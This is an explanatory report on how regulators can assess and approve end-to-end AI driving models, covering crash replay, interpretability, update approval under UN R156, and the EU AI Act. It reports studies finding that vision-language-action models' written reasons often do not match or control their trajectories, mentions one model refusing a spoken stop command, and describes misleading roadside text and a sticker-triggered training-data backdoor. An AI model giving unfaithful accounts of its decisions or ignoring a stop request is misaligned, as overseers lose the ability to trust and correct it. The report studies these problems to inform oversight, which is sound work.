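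The missing 0.3 seconds could have several causes. The model may have recognised the pedestrian only when the whole body was visible, recognised them earlier but predicted that they would stop, or responded only when a car further ahead braked. Each cause requires different training data to fix. The UN group approved a definition of detected objects in February, and a record of them might help identify the cause. But the model's driving may not depend on the objects recorded, just as it may not depend on the classifications that NHTSA requested from Tesla.

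Investigators can learn more by replaying the recorded images through the model, changing one thing at a time. If the model brakes 0.3 seconds earlier when the pedestrian wears a lighter coat, poor contrast probably contributed to the crash. This works only if the recording contains everything the model received, at the same quality. Compressed images from one camera may produce a different response from the one on the road. Requiring a replayable record of every serious crash to be kept would therefore help investigators more than requiring a written reason.

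### Looking inside the network

Engineers can also examine the model's internal values. A heat map, for example, marks the parts of an image that most affect the output. If the vehicle brakes near a pedestrian but the map marks the car in front, the model may not be braking for the pedestrian. Heat maps are easy to misread because they show which areas affect the output without showing what the model has recognised there.

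A probe is a small program that engineers train to read a particular fact, such as "pedestrian ahead", from the model's internal values. If a probe finds the pedestrian half a second before the taxi brakes, the information was available in time, and the delay probably arose later in the calculation. But the model may not have used that information, so engineers need to change the internal values or the image and see whether the driving changes.

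In a review led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025) cite work on explaining scene understanding, motion prediction and planning. They caution that research on some problems in making AI trustworthy is still at an early stage. An authority can already run experiments that change the scene, because these do not require interpreting the network. Heat maps and probes are better suited to helping engineers choose experiments.

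### How Alpamayo writes a reason

Language seems to offer an easier way to understand a model. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe how Nvidia's Alpamayo models produce a reason and a trajectory:

1. The model receives images from four cameras and data on the car's recent motion.
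2. Its language component, Cosmos-Reason, writes one sentence that links a decision to a cause, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side."
3. A separate action component turns random numbers into a trajectory through repeated small corrections, guided by the language component.

The model writes its reason before it produces the trajectory, but this doesn't prove that the reason causes the trajectory. The language component has processed both the images and the written reason, so the action component can rely on information from the images and make little use of the reason.

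### Does the reason control the driving?

To find out, Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, edited the reasons given by four models while keeping the images the same. They deleted some reasons, rewrote others to give a different decision, or inserted a decision from another scene. They then measured how far the trajectory moved, averaged along its length, and subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras.

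| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 0.48 m | 3.28 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 0.07 m | 3.24 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 0.11 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 0.02 m | 2.41 m |

The ORION results come from 799 scenes, and the others from 349 driving events. Alpamayo-1.5 responds most consistently to the meaning of its reasons, but rewriting the decision in them has only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, and deleting them changes almost nothing. AutoVLA and ORION respond more to whether there is any text than to which decision it contains.

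A model whose driving changes little when its stated reasoning is edited isn't necessarily dangerous. Some edits replaced a decision to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path was clear, and a model that still stops is safer than one that follows the false statement. But if it still stops, its stated reasoning is a poor guide to what controls the car.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited reasons matched their driving. When Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes. For Alpamayo-R1, the figure was 59 of 121. Both rates are about what a coin toss would give. AutoVLA's reasons matched in 66 of 74 scenes, but rewriting its decisions had little effect, so a reason can describe a manoeuvre accurately without causing it.

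The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Alpamayo. If a car nudges right around a truck in a left-hand bend, its trajectory can still end to the left of where it started. Small adjustments within a lane are also harder to match than full turns at a junction. Even so, the result is a good reason to check Alpamayo's stated direction against the trajectory before relying on it.

In another test, Manalu and colleagues prepared 425 cases across three models by digitally removing the object named in a model's reason, such as a stopped truck. The new reasons no longer mentioned the missing object, which suggests that the text depends on the images. But the trajectories did not always follow the new reasons. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's stated manoeuvre changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its trajectory stayed almost the same.

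### Can the models identify causes?

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify which objects affect the car. In one example, a car approaches a green light, with a pedestrian near the crossing and a vehicle parked at the roadside. The light affects what the car does now, the pedestrian would affect it if they stepped out, and the parked vehicle is irrelevant. They put 7,285 questions of this kind to ten driving models and three general ones.

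The best model, a general one with the same language backbone as Alpamayo-1.5, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, so training for driving may have weakened its ability to answer such questions. However, Chembu and colleagues counted answers their software could not read as wrong, so Alpamayo's low score may partly reflect formatting.

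Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = −0.1) between the quality of a model's answers and the accuracy of its trajectories. They compared only 13 models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5. The finding is better evidence that good answers don't guarantee good driving than that the two are unrelated.

Chembu and colleagues also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons in one scene and saw no change in its trajectory. Manalu and colleagues found a modest average effect over hundreds of scenes. The two results are compatible, because an average effect can easily be absent from a single scene.

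Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. The reduction in close encounters that Nvidia reported for Alpamayo-R1 is evidence that its reasoning is functional, but not that it is faithful. Additional training can improve faithfulness. Gammelli and Pavone's method raised it by 4% and 18% over two other training methods, with competitive driving performance.

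*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) tries to correct the training examples instead. A rule-based planner drives, and software turns the planner's record of constraints and safety checks into the written reason, so each reason in the training data reflects what determined the motion. This is better than having someone write a plausible reason afterwards, but the trained network may still learn to produce the reason and the trajectory separately.

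### Why a plausible reason is weak evidence

Suppose an assessor thinks a model that brakes at crossings is equally likely to be responding to pedestrians or to the brake lights of the car in front. A model that responds to pedestrians writes "yield to the pedestrian" in 98% of these scenes. A model that responds to brake lights writes the same thing in 95% of them, because it has learned from similar texts. After reading the sentence, the assessor should be only 51% confident that the model responds to pedestrians.

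Now suppose the assessor digitally removes the car in front. The model that responds to pedestrians still brakes in 98% of scenes, while the other brakes in 20%. If the model under test brakes, the assessor's confidence that it responds to pedestrians rises from 50% to 83%. The assessor learns far more from this one experiment than from the written reason, and the experiment works equally well on a model that produces no text.

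Developers can also train a model to write more convincing reasons without changing how it drives. An approval authority that rewarded convincing explanations would encourage this. Written reasons are still useful for finding problems. If a model often mentions pedestrians who are not there, engineers should investigate, whether or not the text affects how the vehicle drives.

### Words as instructions

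Models that process language may also respond to words from outside, such as a passenger's request to go faster or a handheld sign reading "road closed". When Manalu and colleagues replaced the decisions in Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with their opposites, its trajectory moved by 0.60 metres on average. Because they inserted the text directly into the reasoning, this is only indirect evidence about words that reach a car through its microphone or cameras.

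Several EU requirements limit what such words may do, although the 2022 regulation doesn't mention spoken commands to a language model:

- **Speed and distance:** The car must keep to speed limits and maintain appropriate distances, whatever a passenger says. But a passenger could still talk the model into driving at 50 km/h where 30 km/h would be sensible.
- **Stopping:** Passengers must have a way to request a stop. One of the models tested by Feakins and colleagues refused a spoken instruction to stop, so a button that bypasses the language model is a safer way to comply.
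- **Signs and officials:** The car must respond appropriately to traffic signs and interact safely with police officers and road workers. A developer therefore can't simply train the model to ignore all words. It has to distinguish a real temporary sign from a prank or an advertisement.
- **Unauthorised access:** The car must meet UN R155, the regulation on vehicle cybersecurity. This should help against an attacker who inserts text through a network connection, but someone with a printed sign doesn't need access to the car's software.

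The UN definition of the driving task leaves out the choice of destination and route, which makes it a sensible boundary for what passengers may ask for. A passenger can safely say "take me to the station" as long as the driving system decides how to drive there. But "overtake that lorry" is a request for a specific manoeuvre, which is a driving decision. Ordinary software could pass on requests about destinations and block those about manoeuvres, and it would be easier to verify than the language model's judgment.

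The model's response to signs needs testing, because it receives them in the same images as the road. An assessor could run 200 scenes with and without misleading text on a van or a poster and compare the trajectories. If the text changes the car's behaviour in even a few scenes, the manufacturer should have to fix the problem or show that an independent safeguard makes it harmless.

### Should approval depend on an explanation?

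Wijbenga and colleagues argue that even developers can find deep learning models difficult to explain, which is a problem for transparency and accountability. Japan has raised a similar concern about black-box models at the UN. An explanation would also help an authority predict what a car will do in new situations. Ullrich and colleagues describe a street where a school has just let out and children may cross between parked cars. A car that slows there because it has recognised the danger will probably slow near other schools, but a car that slows only because of a waiting bus may not.

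The case for judging a model by its behaviour alone is that a car's safety depends on how it drives. Examiners do not ask human drivers to explain every time they brake, and people's explanations of their own split-second decisions can be wrong too. A strict duty to explain could keep a safer car off the road because its model is harder to interpret. It could also favour models that write fluent explanations, even though the experiments give little reason to trust those explanations.

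However, tests and driven kilometres can't show before approval that a car is safe enough. The EU regulation suggests an acceptance criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, and showing with 95% confidence that a car meets it would take about 30 million hours without a death. Authorities need some way to judge how a car will behave in situations its tests did not cover, and knowing which features of a scene control its driving would help.

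A reasonable rule would require evidence of what causes the car's decisions, without requiring the model to explain them in writing. The manufacturer would state which features of a scene should make the car brake, and the authority would check by adding or removing those features. If a manufacturer wanted to use the model's written reasons in its safety case, it would first have to show that they match the driving and that changing them changes what the car does. On the results so far, Alpamayo-1.5's reasons for moving left or right would fail the test of matching the driving.

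## What happens when an approved model is retrained and updated?

A test result for an end-to-end driving model applies only to the set of weights that was tested. Developers retrain these models to fix faults, but the new version may also drive differently in situations they didn't mean to change. Under UN rules, the manufacturer decides whether an update affects the car's approval and, if it does, returns to the approval authority before releasing it. In the United States, a manufacturer can send the update to customers without seeking approval first. In both cases, any problems the tests missed have to be found through reports from the road.

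### The manufacturer's update system

UN R156 covers software updates to cars, vans, buses, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles. A manufacturer has to pass two assessments, one of its organisation and one of the vehicle type, according to *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software company itemis.

The first assessment concerns the software update management system, the processes a company uses to prepare, check, record and deliver updates. The authority audits these processes and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the company must:

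1. identify the cars that should receive it, and confirm that it is compatible with their hardware and software;
2. identify other systems that depend on the software it is changing;
3. assess whether the update affects any approved system;
4. record the purpose of the update, the result of that assessment, and confirmation that the software passed verification and validation;
5. inform the user and deliver the update securely, with a way to restore the old version or make the car safe if installation fails.

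The third step determines whether the authority gets involved. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) lists three things to consider: whether entries in the approval file need to change, whether earlier test results no longer cover the modified vehicle, and whether changes to the car's functions affect its approval. The company makes this assessment itself, so if it wrongly concludes that an update has no effect, the authority may not find out until it next audits the records.

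The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) distinguishes two ways to amend an approval, so an update can have four outcomes:

| Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Approved systems and the approval file stay the same | No action by the authority; the company records its reasons |
| The file changes, but no test or inspection needs repeating | Revision of the approval |
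| Further tests or inspections are necessary | Extension of the approval |
| The change is too great for the existing approval | New approval |

R156 also introduced the RXSWIN, an identification number for approved software. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation. UL's *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* gives the example of steering equipment, which R79 covers. Its identifier starts with "RX79", followed by the steering software's version number.

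The manufacturer must change the RXSWIN when new software leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval, but not for every update. Two cars with the same RXSWIN can therefore have different model weights. An inspector who wants to know which weights a car has must consult the manufacturer's register, which lists the software versions behind each RXSWIN and data for checking that the files are intact.

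One authority can audit a company's update processes while another approves its cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany reported a case in which this split caused problems with assessment and enforcement, and proposed that one authority do both. Britain objected that this would have huge consequences for carmakers that use several authorities. Germany's concern is especially relevant to learned models, because an authority that has never examined how a company trains its model is poorly placed to judge whether retraining matters.

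### New weights for junctions

Suppose a carmaker has R171 approval for a driver assistance system that uses an end-to-end model. The car sometimes sets off from a junction while the light is still red, so the company adds 50,000 junction clips to the training data and retrains the model. In simulation, the retrained model makes this mistake in 0.1% of junction scenes, down from 1%.

The company also simulates 5,000 motorway lane changes in which the assisted car travels at 100 km/h and another car approaches from behind at 130 km/h. R171 requires a gap of at least 43 metres in that situation. The smallest gap the old version accepted was 51 metres, but the new version accepts one of 44 metres. The drivers in the junction clips may have pulled out into fairly small gaps, and training on those clips may have led the model to accept smaller gaps on the motorway too.

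The company should record that the update affects lane changes, which R171 regulates, even though neither version broke the rule in these simulations. The lane-change test results came from the old weights, and the smallest margin has since shrunk from 8 metres to 1, so those results no longer apply to the updated car. The approval file may not need changes, because the network has the same layers and cameras as before.

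The company should therefore ask for an extension, and the technical service should repeat the lane-change tests and any junction tests. The RXSWIN for R171 then changes. A new approval would be excessive, since the system still has the same task, sensors and operating conditions.

### Which function did the update affect?

With a modular system, the engineers could have changed only the software that handles junctions. The old lane-change results would still apply as long as the lane-change planner and its inputs stayed the same.

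Retraining an end-to-end model can change almost every weight, and the same weights produce turns, lane changes and braking. On a strict reading of R156, every retraining affects every function, so the authority should repeat all its tests. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs for Tesla's system, and repeating them for each new version would make frequent updates impractical. On a lenient reading, the network has only one function, driving, which it still performs, so no retraining would ever need an extension of the approval, and the approval would be almost meaningless after the first update.

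Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem. They could keep the old weights, train a small additional network for junctions and have conventional software switch it on only there. Motorway lane changes would then come from the same calculation as before. However, the company would also have to test the switch, and after ten such fixes it would have something close to a modular system again.

Updating a network that serves several approved systems also adds paperwork. Under one interpretation, given in a question paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the latest version of the regulation requires an RXSWIN for every type approval that the manufacturer assesses during an update, unless it plans no updates for that system. If the network also contributes to emergency braking, which has its own UN regulation, the manufacturer has to assess that approval as well.

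In May 2026, GRVA considered a proposal to add rules on software identification (RXSWIN) to 13 regulations, including R171. The proposal would also let a carmaker obtain separate approvals for software in new cars and in cars already on the road, which would help it update a car model it no longer makes. OICA, the international carmakers' association, has doubted the value of adding RXSWIN rules to every regulation because they could create circular references with R156 (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026)). Neither the proposal nor the objection addresses how to identify an affected function within one network.

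### What regression evidence could settle

A more workable approach is to define an affected function by how the car behaves. If lane changes differ measurably between the old and new versions of the model, the update affects lane changes, even if the developers did not intend to change them.

The company can start by running both versions through the same scenes. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 scenes and the new one fails 80. The new version may have fixed 60 failures and introduced 40 new ones. An authority that sees only the totals would miss those 40 regressions, so it should ask for a list of them. If most of them involve lane changes, it knows to repeat the lane-change tests.

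If the update causes no regressions in a random sample of 3,000 lane changes that the old version handled correctly, the company can be 95% confident that it breaks no more than about 0.1% of such scenes. As the example with the 44-metre gap shows, the company should compare margins as well as passes and failures.

The company can use recorded images to look for unexpected changes at low cost. It could run both versions on a million clips and find those where the planned paths differ by more than half a metre. If 30,000 clips differ and 10,000 of those are not near a junction, engineers can sort them by type of manoeuvre and use the results to choose closed-loop and track tests. This open-loop comparison shows where the driving has changed, but not whether the change is safe.

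Regression tests also become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a company trains 20 candidate versions, each with a true failure rate of 2%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 scenes. Each should fail about 20, but by chance the best will probably fail only about 12. If the company releases that version and reports its score, the reported failure rate will be about 40% too low. The authority can avoid this by testing the chosen version on scenes the company has never seen.

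A staged release can find some of the remaining problems. If 400 cars get the new version and each drives 60 km a week with it, they cover 96,000 km in four weeks. An update that doubles hard braking from once every 5,000 km to once every 2,500 km should produce about 38 events in that distance instead of 19, a large enough difference to notice. But if serious crashes happen once every 8 million km, the same 400 cars would take more than six years, on average, to have one.

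The authority and manufacturer could agree on these tests, and on how large a change is acceptable, before retraining begins. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already accepts such plans for AI in medical devices. An update within the limits could then get a quick extension of the approval, while one that exceeds them would need a fuller assessment. The next section covers the UN's 2024 recommendation on AI updates and a Dutch proposal to avoid re-approving new models, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises.

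### What cybersecurity rules add

Anyone who can install new weights can change how thousands of cars drive. UN R155 therefore requires the manufacturer to have a cybersecurity management system and to analyse threats to the vehicle, including attacks on its update process. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, R155's requirements map closely to ISO 21434, and ISO 24089 is the closest equivalent for R156.

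The usual defence against tampering with an update is a digital signature. The company signs the file of new weights with a secret key, and the car rejects any file whose signature doesn't match. As long as the key stays secret, an attacker can't get the car to accept weights altered on their way to it. A signature gives no protection if someone has tampered with the training data, because the company will then sign the harmful weights itself.

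An attacker might add clips to a shared dataset in which cars ignore stop signs that have a particular sticker. A model trained on those clips could pass every ordinary test and fail only at signs with the sticker. R155 covers the development phase and risks from suppliers, so an auditor can ask who can add or change training clips. The company should also record which data went into each version, so it can identify the affected models if it later discovers the tampering.

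### Updates to the exempted Tesla system

RDW has to assess more than the usual R156 questions when Tesla updates its system. Gouweleeuw and Mostert list assessing how software updates affect Article 39 exemptions as one of the tasks that follow approval. New weights can weaken the evidence behind an exemption even if they cause no new conflict with R171.

Tesla's cut in the maximum speed offset was easy to assess because RDW can check the new setting directly, and a lower limit hardly undermines earlier evidence of safety. A retrained model is harder to assess. If it takes city turns faster while the driver's hands are off the wheel, Tesla should have to show again that those turns are as safe as ones the driver commands.

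Gouweleeuw and Mostert give no criteria for how much new evidence an update needs. The first assessment took more than 18 months, so repeating even a tenth of that work for each update would delay each new version by almost two months. They describe continued contact between the authority and the manufacturer, and monitoring designed around each exemption, which should help RDW decide which updates need close attention.

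Under EU law, the authority that granted an approval also handles changes to it. If the member states approve Tesla's system on 15 December, RDW's judgement about each new set of weights will therefore affect roads across the Union.

### Chinese filing and American recalls

China requires carmakers to file updates with the government and treats some of them more strictly than others. Under a notice that the industry ministry issued in April 2022, a company files information about its own update capabilities, its vehicle models and each update:

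| Type of update | What the carmaker must do |
|---|---|
| No change to technical performance in safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection | File it, then release it |
| A change in one of those areas | Also submit evidence that the updated car still meets the requirements |
| A change to automated driving at Level 3 or above | Get the ministry's approval first |

A carmaker that fixes a defect with an update must also file a recall plan with the market regulator. Since January 2026, a mandatory standard on software updates, GB 44496-2024, has added requirements similar to those of R156.

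The Chinese categories have the same problem as R156. If a company like XPENG retrains a vision-language-action model to park more smoothly, the new weights may also change how the car brakes. The company can justify using the first category only if it has evidence that nothing relevant to safety has changed.

American manufacturers need no federal approval for an update. But if a company determines that its software has a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and carry out a recall, even if the car can install the remedy overnight. The agency doesn't approve the remedy in advance, but it can later investigate whether the remedy worked.

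Waymo's recall of about 3,000 robotaxis in December 2025 shows how an update to a largely learned system can be handled. The cars could drive past a stopped school bus while its red lights were flashing. Waymo had installed new software across the fleet to fix this by 17 November, before the recall, but the Austin school district continued to report violations afterwards.

An authority with approval powers could have tested the new software around school buses before its release and might have found it inadequate. But during the tests, the cars would have kept driving with the older and possibly worse version, unless the authority had also restricted the service. A sensible rule for urgent fixes would let the company release them quickly but limit where or when the cars can drive until the company has shown that the fix works.

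Waymo also has to preserve the school-bus fix when it retrains the model. Retraining can weaken behaviour that a model learned from examples, whereas a rule in ordinary code stays until someone removes it. The school-bus scenes therefore need to stay in the regression tests for every future version.

### What manufacturers must report

R185 requires the manufacturer to monitor its cars after approval, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authority. According to Connected Automated Driving, the reports cover critical and significant occurrences. Sidley explains that the manufacturer must also use what it learns to reconsider the hazards in its safety case. R185 is not in force, so no manufacturer has had to file a report under it.

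One reportable occurrence is a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, typically a controlled stop, when it needs to. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out in April that the text does not require a report under this heading if the car stops in an unsafe place. A robotaxi that makes a controlled stop but blocks a fire station might therefore not count. This matters for a learned driver because choosing a good place to stop takes judgement, and the model may do it badly without any component failing.

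The draft guidance includes report templates and thresholds for critical occurrences (GlobalAutoRegs), but Britain has called the definition of a critical occurrence logically inconsistent and found conflicts between the templates. If two companies interpret the definition differently, an authority cannot fairly compare their records.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles requires prompt notice of critical occurrences, a report within one month on certain problems that the manufacturer has to remedy, and a general report every year. Britain's pilot scheme is faster and requires initial notice within 24 hours.

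For Tesla's supervised system, RDW has changed the general report from yearly to monthly "for the time being". At the pace of the first ten weeks, Dutch Teslas would drive about 11 million km a month with the system. If an update introduced a fault causing a minor collision every 2 million km, about five such collisions would occur before a monthly report and 65 before a yearly one. Monthly reports also help to separate software versions, since a yearly total might combine a dozen of them and one bad month could go unnoticed in the average. Even monthly reports should list each version separately, because cars do not all install an update on the same day.

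RDW can respond to the reports by investigating further or imposing measures on the manufacturer. Under R185, the authority that granted the approval will have the main responsibility and can ultimately withdraw the approval.

### When the whole fleet has the same fault

Cars that share a driving model can all make the same mistake. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures across a fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

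A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed why this is useful even without new software. Waymo's cars could handle dark traffic lights, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do. So many requests arrived at once that the replies took too long, and cars stopped in the road until Waymo suspended the service. Testing one car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed the problem.

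The simplest response to a faulty update is to restore the previous version, which the authority has already approved. In the earlier example, that would bring back the safer lane changes but also the mistakes at red lights. The company could instead turn off automatic lane changes and keep the new junction behaviour, if separate software can block them. It should decide on these options and rehearse them before release, because a fault can recur quickly in a large fleet. If 40,000 cars each drive 60 km a week, they cover about 340,000 km a day, and a fault that appears every 100,000 km would occur about three times a day.

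Switching off a driverless service can also be dangerous. Britain's October paper on remote support describes remote termination, which disables automated driving features until someone lifts the block. If a company did this to 1,000 robotaxis in one city at once, the stopped cars could obstruct ambulances and leave passengers in dangerous places. A recovery plan should therefore let cars finish their trips or park where the fault allows it, and stop them immediately only when driving any further would be more dangerous than stopping.

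The Commission also wants measurable criteria for classifying occurrences, including thresholds for delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during a collision. These thresholds need to account for who was hit. A two-tonne car striking a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h loses less than 2 km/h from the impact itself, so a threshold based on the car's delta-V alone could exclude a fatal crash. A 12-tonne bus that runs into a stationary 1.5-tonne car at 30 km/h might slow by only 3 km/h while the car is thrown forward at 27 km/h.

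Other proposals from the Commission would clarify which duties belong to the operator and which to the manufacturer, set confidentiality rules for sharing the data, and explicitly link findings from the road to corrective action and a review of the approval. This link is particularly important for a model that changes often. If reports show that lane changes have become riskier since the last update, the authority should be able to reopen the decision that allowed that update and require better regression evidence for the next.

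## Are regulators writing rules specific to AI?

Regulators have written very few binding rules specifically for AI in cars. The EU's AI Act leaves most of its requirements for high-risk AI to vehicle law, which has not yet adopted them. At the UN, governments have agreed only on non-binding guidance. In October 2026, Japan proposed considering requirements for end-to-end systems, while the Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage AI.

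### How the AI Act treats cars

The AI Act is a general EU law that has been taking effect in stages since August 2024. Its most extensive duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component of a product, if EU law requires a third party to assess that product. A driving model in a type-approved car should meet this definition.

Articles 8 to 15 contain the main requirements for high-risk systems. Whether they apply directly depends on Annex I of the Act, which sorts EU product laws into two lists. They apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys and medical devices. Section B contains the laws on vehicles and aviation, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added machinery. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products:

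- Article 6(1), which determines whether a system is high-risk.
- Article 60a, which lets member states allow tests in real-world conditions.
- Articles 102 to 112, which amend vehicle law and other product laws, set transitional rules and provide for reviews of the Act.
- Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test programmes known as regulatory sandboxes, but only once vehicle law includes the high-risk requirements.

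Two of the amendments to vehicle law connect it to the Act. The European Commission's *Article 107* requires the Commission to take the Act's Articles 8 to 15 "into account" when it adopts certain rules on AI safety components under the main vehicle approval law. The European Commission's *Article 109* creates the same duty for detailed rules on automated vehicles, such as Regulation 2022/1426. Both have applied since 27 July 2026, so the duty did not yet apply when the Commission amended that regulation in March, but it will apply if the Commission lifts the limit of 1,500 robotaxis per type.

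Much of what the Act requires already has some counterpart in vehicle rules. The left-hand column follows the list of requirements in Fernández Llorca and colleagues:

| AI Act requirement | Nearest vehicle rule | What the Act could add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Safety management system | Little |
| Data governance | General safety management duties | Quality criteria for training and test recordings |
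| Technical documentation | Safety case and approval file | Details of how the company trained the model |
| Record-keeping | Data storage system for automated driving | Little |
| Transparency | Information for users | Help for operators in interpreting the model's output |
| Human oversight | Driver monitoring in supervised cars | Unclear for a car with nobody on board who can step in |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Behavioural tests and UN R155 | Declared accuracy figures |

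The data requirement would affect end-to-end models most, because so much of their behaviour comes from recordings. But "take into account" is a weak instruction. For machinery, the Commission must adopt rules that reflect the Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. Vehicle law has no such deadline and, according to the Omnibus's preamble, will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

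The high-risk classification in Article 6(1) will apply to vehicle safety components from August 2028, but Article 2(2) still excludes them from the high-risk obligations. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), from the mobility industry body ERTICO, misleadingly gives that date as the start of the obligations. The Commission's duty also doesn't extend to individual exemptions under Article 39, so member states can vote on Tesla's system on 15 December without checking it against the AI Act.

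The Act's transparency duties have a similar gap. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI. This duty covers a voice assistant that only plays music. But if one vision-language-action model both talks to passengers and drives the car, the whole system is high-risk, and on a literal reading Article 2(2) exempts it from this duty as well.

### What the 2026 changes did

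The Omnibus clarified which parts of a car count as safety components. Fernández Llorca and colleagues had found the term hard to apply, because EU machinery law defines a safety component as something the machine can work without, such as an emergency stop, but almost every part of a driverless car that matters for safety is also needed for driving.

Under the amended Act, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is always a safety component, while AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or user assistance is not. A driving model is therefore a safety component even if the carmaker markets it as a convenience, because it could fail to brake for a pedestrian. In a modular car, a separate network that only chooses scenic routes would probably not meet the definition. An end-to-end model meets it as a whole, because it uses the same weights for comfortable and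 emergency stops.

Under Article 60a, which is also new, a member state that wants to allow tests must adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the developer must agree a test plan with the authority. Existing rules on vehicle testing still apply. The tests are meant to check whether a system meets Articles 8 to 15, although those articles don't yet bind carmakers. The tests could still be useful if the Commission used the results to decide how to write the data requirement for cars.

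### Do the rules for general-purpose models reach a driving model?

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 2(2) excludes AI systems in vehicles but doesn't mention these models. A company that puts a general-purpose image-and-language model on the EU market therefore still has duties under these rules, even if a carmaker uses the model for driving. It must give technical documentation to companies that build on the model and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are usually exempt from the documentation duty but must still publish the summary.

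This would give a carmaker some of the information about pretrained weights that it needs for a safety case. But a general summary is unlikely to include how many training images show wheelchair users at dusk. It is less clear what happens if a carmaker outside Europe builds the model into its software and only the finished car reaches the EU.

A network that only drives is probably not a general-purpose model, because it performs one task. A vision-language-action model is harder to classify, because it may still be able to describe pictures or answer questions after the carmaker has adapted it, though training for driving can weaken those abilities. Its classification depends on what it can still do competently.

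The Omnibus also settled who supervises a car built on such a model. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for many AI systems developed by the same corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model, but not for systems in vehicles and other Annex I products. If Waymo launched in the EU, the Commission would supervise Google's Gemini as a model, while vehicle authorities would supervise the driving system Waymo trained with it. This makes sense because vehicle authorities know how to test cars, but it leaves open who should examine how Gemini's general training affects the driving.

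Under the amended Article 25 of the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model within it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. Suppliers of many free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. This duty could have helped carmakers obtain information from model suppliers, but Article 2(2) excludes it for vehicles. The Commission does not have to take it into account in vehicle rules, because Articles 107 and 109 refer only to Articles 8 to 15. The Commission's March amendment on driverless vehicles requires manufacturers to have arrangements with organisations that help develop the driving system, but it doesn't oblige a model supplier to cooperate. The Commission would do well to add such an obligation, since a carmaker cannot document training that it didn't carry out.

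### From guidance to a working group

GRVA has worked on AI since 2020, and WP.29 adopted the resulting document, WP.29/1182, in June 2024. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises it. The document defines AI-based systems and lists uses of AI supplied by industry. It recommends that companies validate AI systems before deploying them, and that an update to an AI function should not "significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification".

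This recommendation is broadly consistent with R156, but the summary gives no test for "significantly". In the earlier example of retraining for junctions, the smallest gap the car accepted for a motorway lane change shrank from 51 metres to 44. One authority might call that significant because most of the safety margin above the legal minimum of 43 metres disappeared, while another might not because the gap was still legal.

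In March 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), Britain and Germany told WP.29 that manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions. They said that approval authorities and their technical services lacked "a frame of reference for auditing such development processes", and that general AI laws, which different regions were developing separately, might not suit cars. WP.29 agreed to set up a working group co-chaired by Britain and the United States. The group is to review existing standards, research and law, write guidance on good practice, and consider whether further work is needed.

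### The catalogue of risks

The group produced a draft reference document for WP.29 in June 2026. An April version of its risk catalogue listed 23 risks, each linked to a stage in an AI system's life. OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and suppliers, submitted a version with 14. Britain wanted to add six organisational risks, such as a lack of independence between the staff who develop a model and those who verify it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* describes seven risks in the June draft that affect a system throughout its life, including poor documentation and "process drift", in which a company gradually stops following its own procedures.

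The catalogue is useful to an auditor if it leads to specific questions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the May draft, which explicitly covers end-to-end systems. The risks in this table come from that draft, but the examples are hypothetical.

| Risk | Example | What an auditor could request |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong definition of the intended use | The company trained the model in cities but also sells it for mountain roads | A list of road types, with the training and test data for each |
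| Black-box behaviour | The car slows outside a school, but nobody knows why | Results from the same scene with one feature removed at a time |
| Distribution shift | A model trained in California meets Dutch streets full of cyclists | Separate test results for Dutch streets |
| Insufficient test coverage | No test includes a tram pulling away from a stop | The reasoning behind the list of tests |
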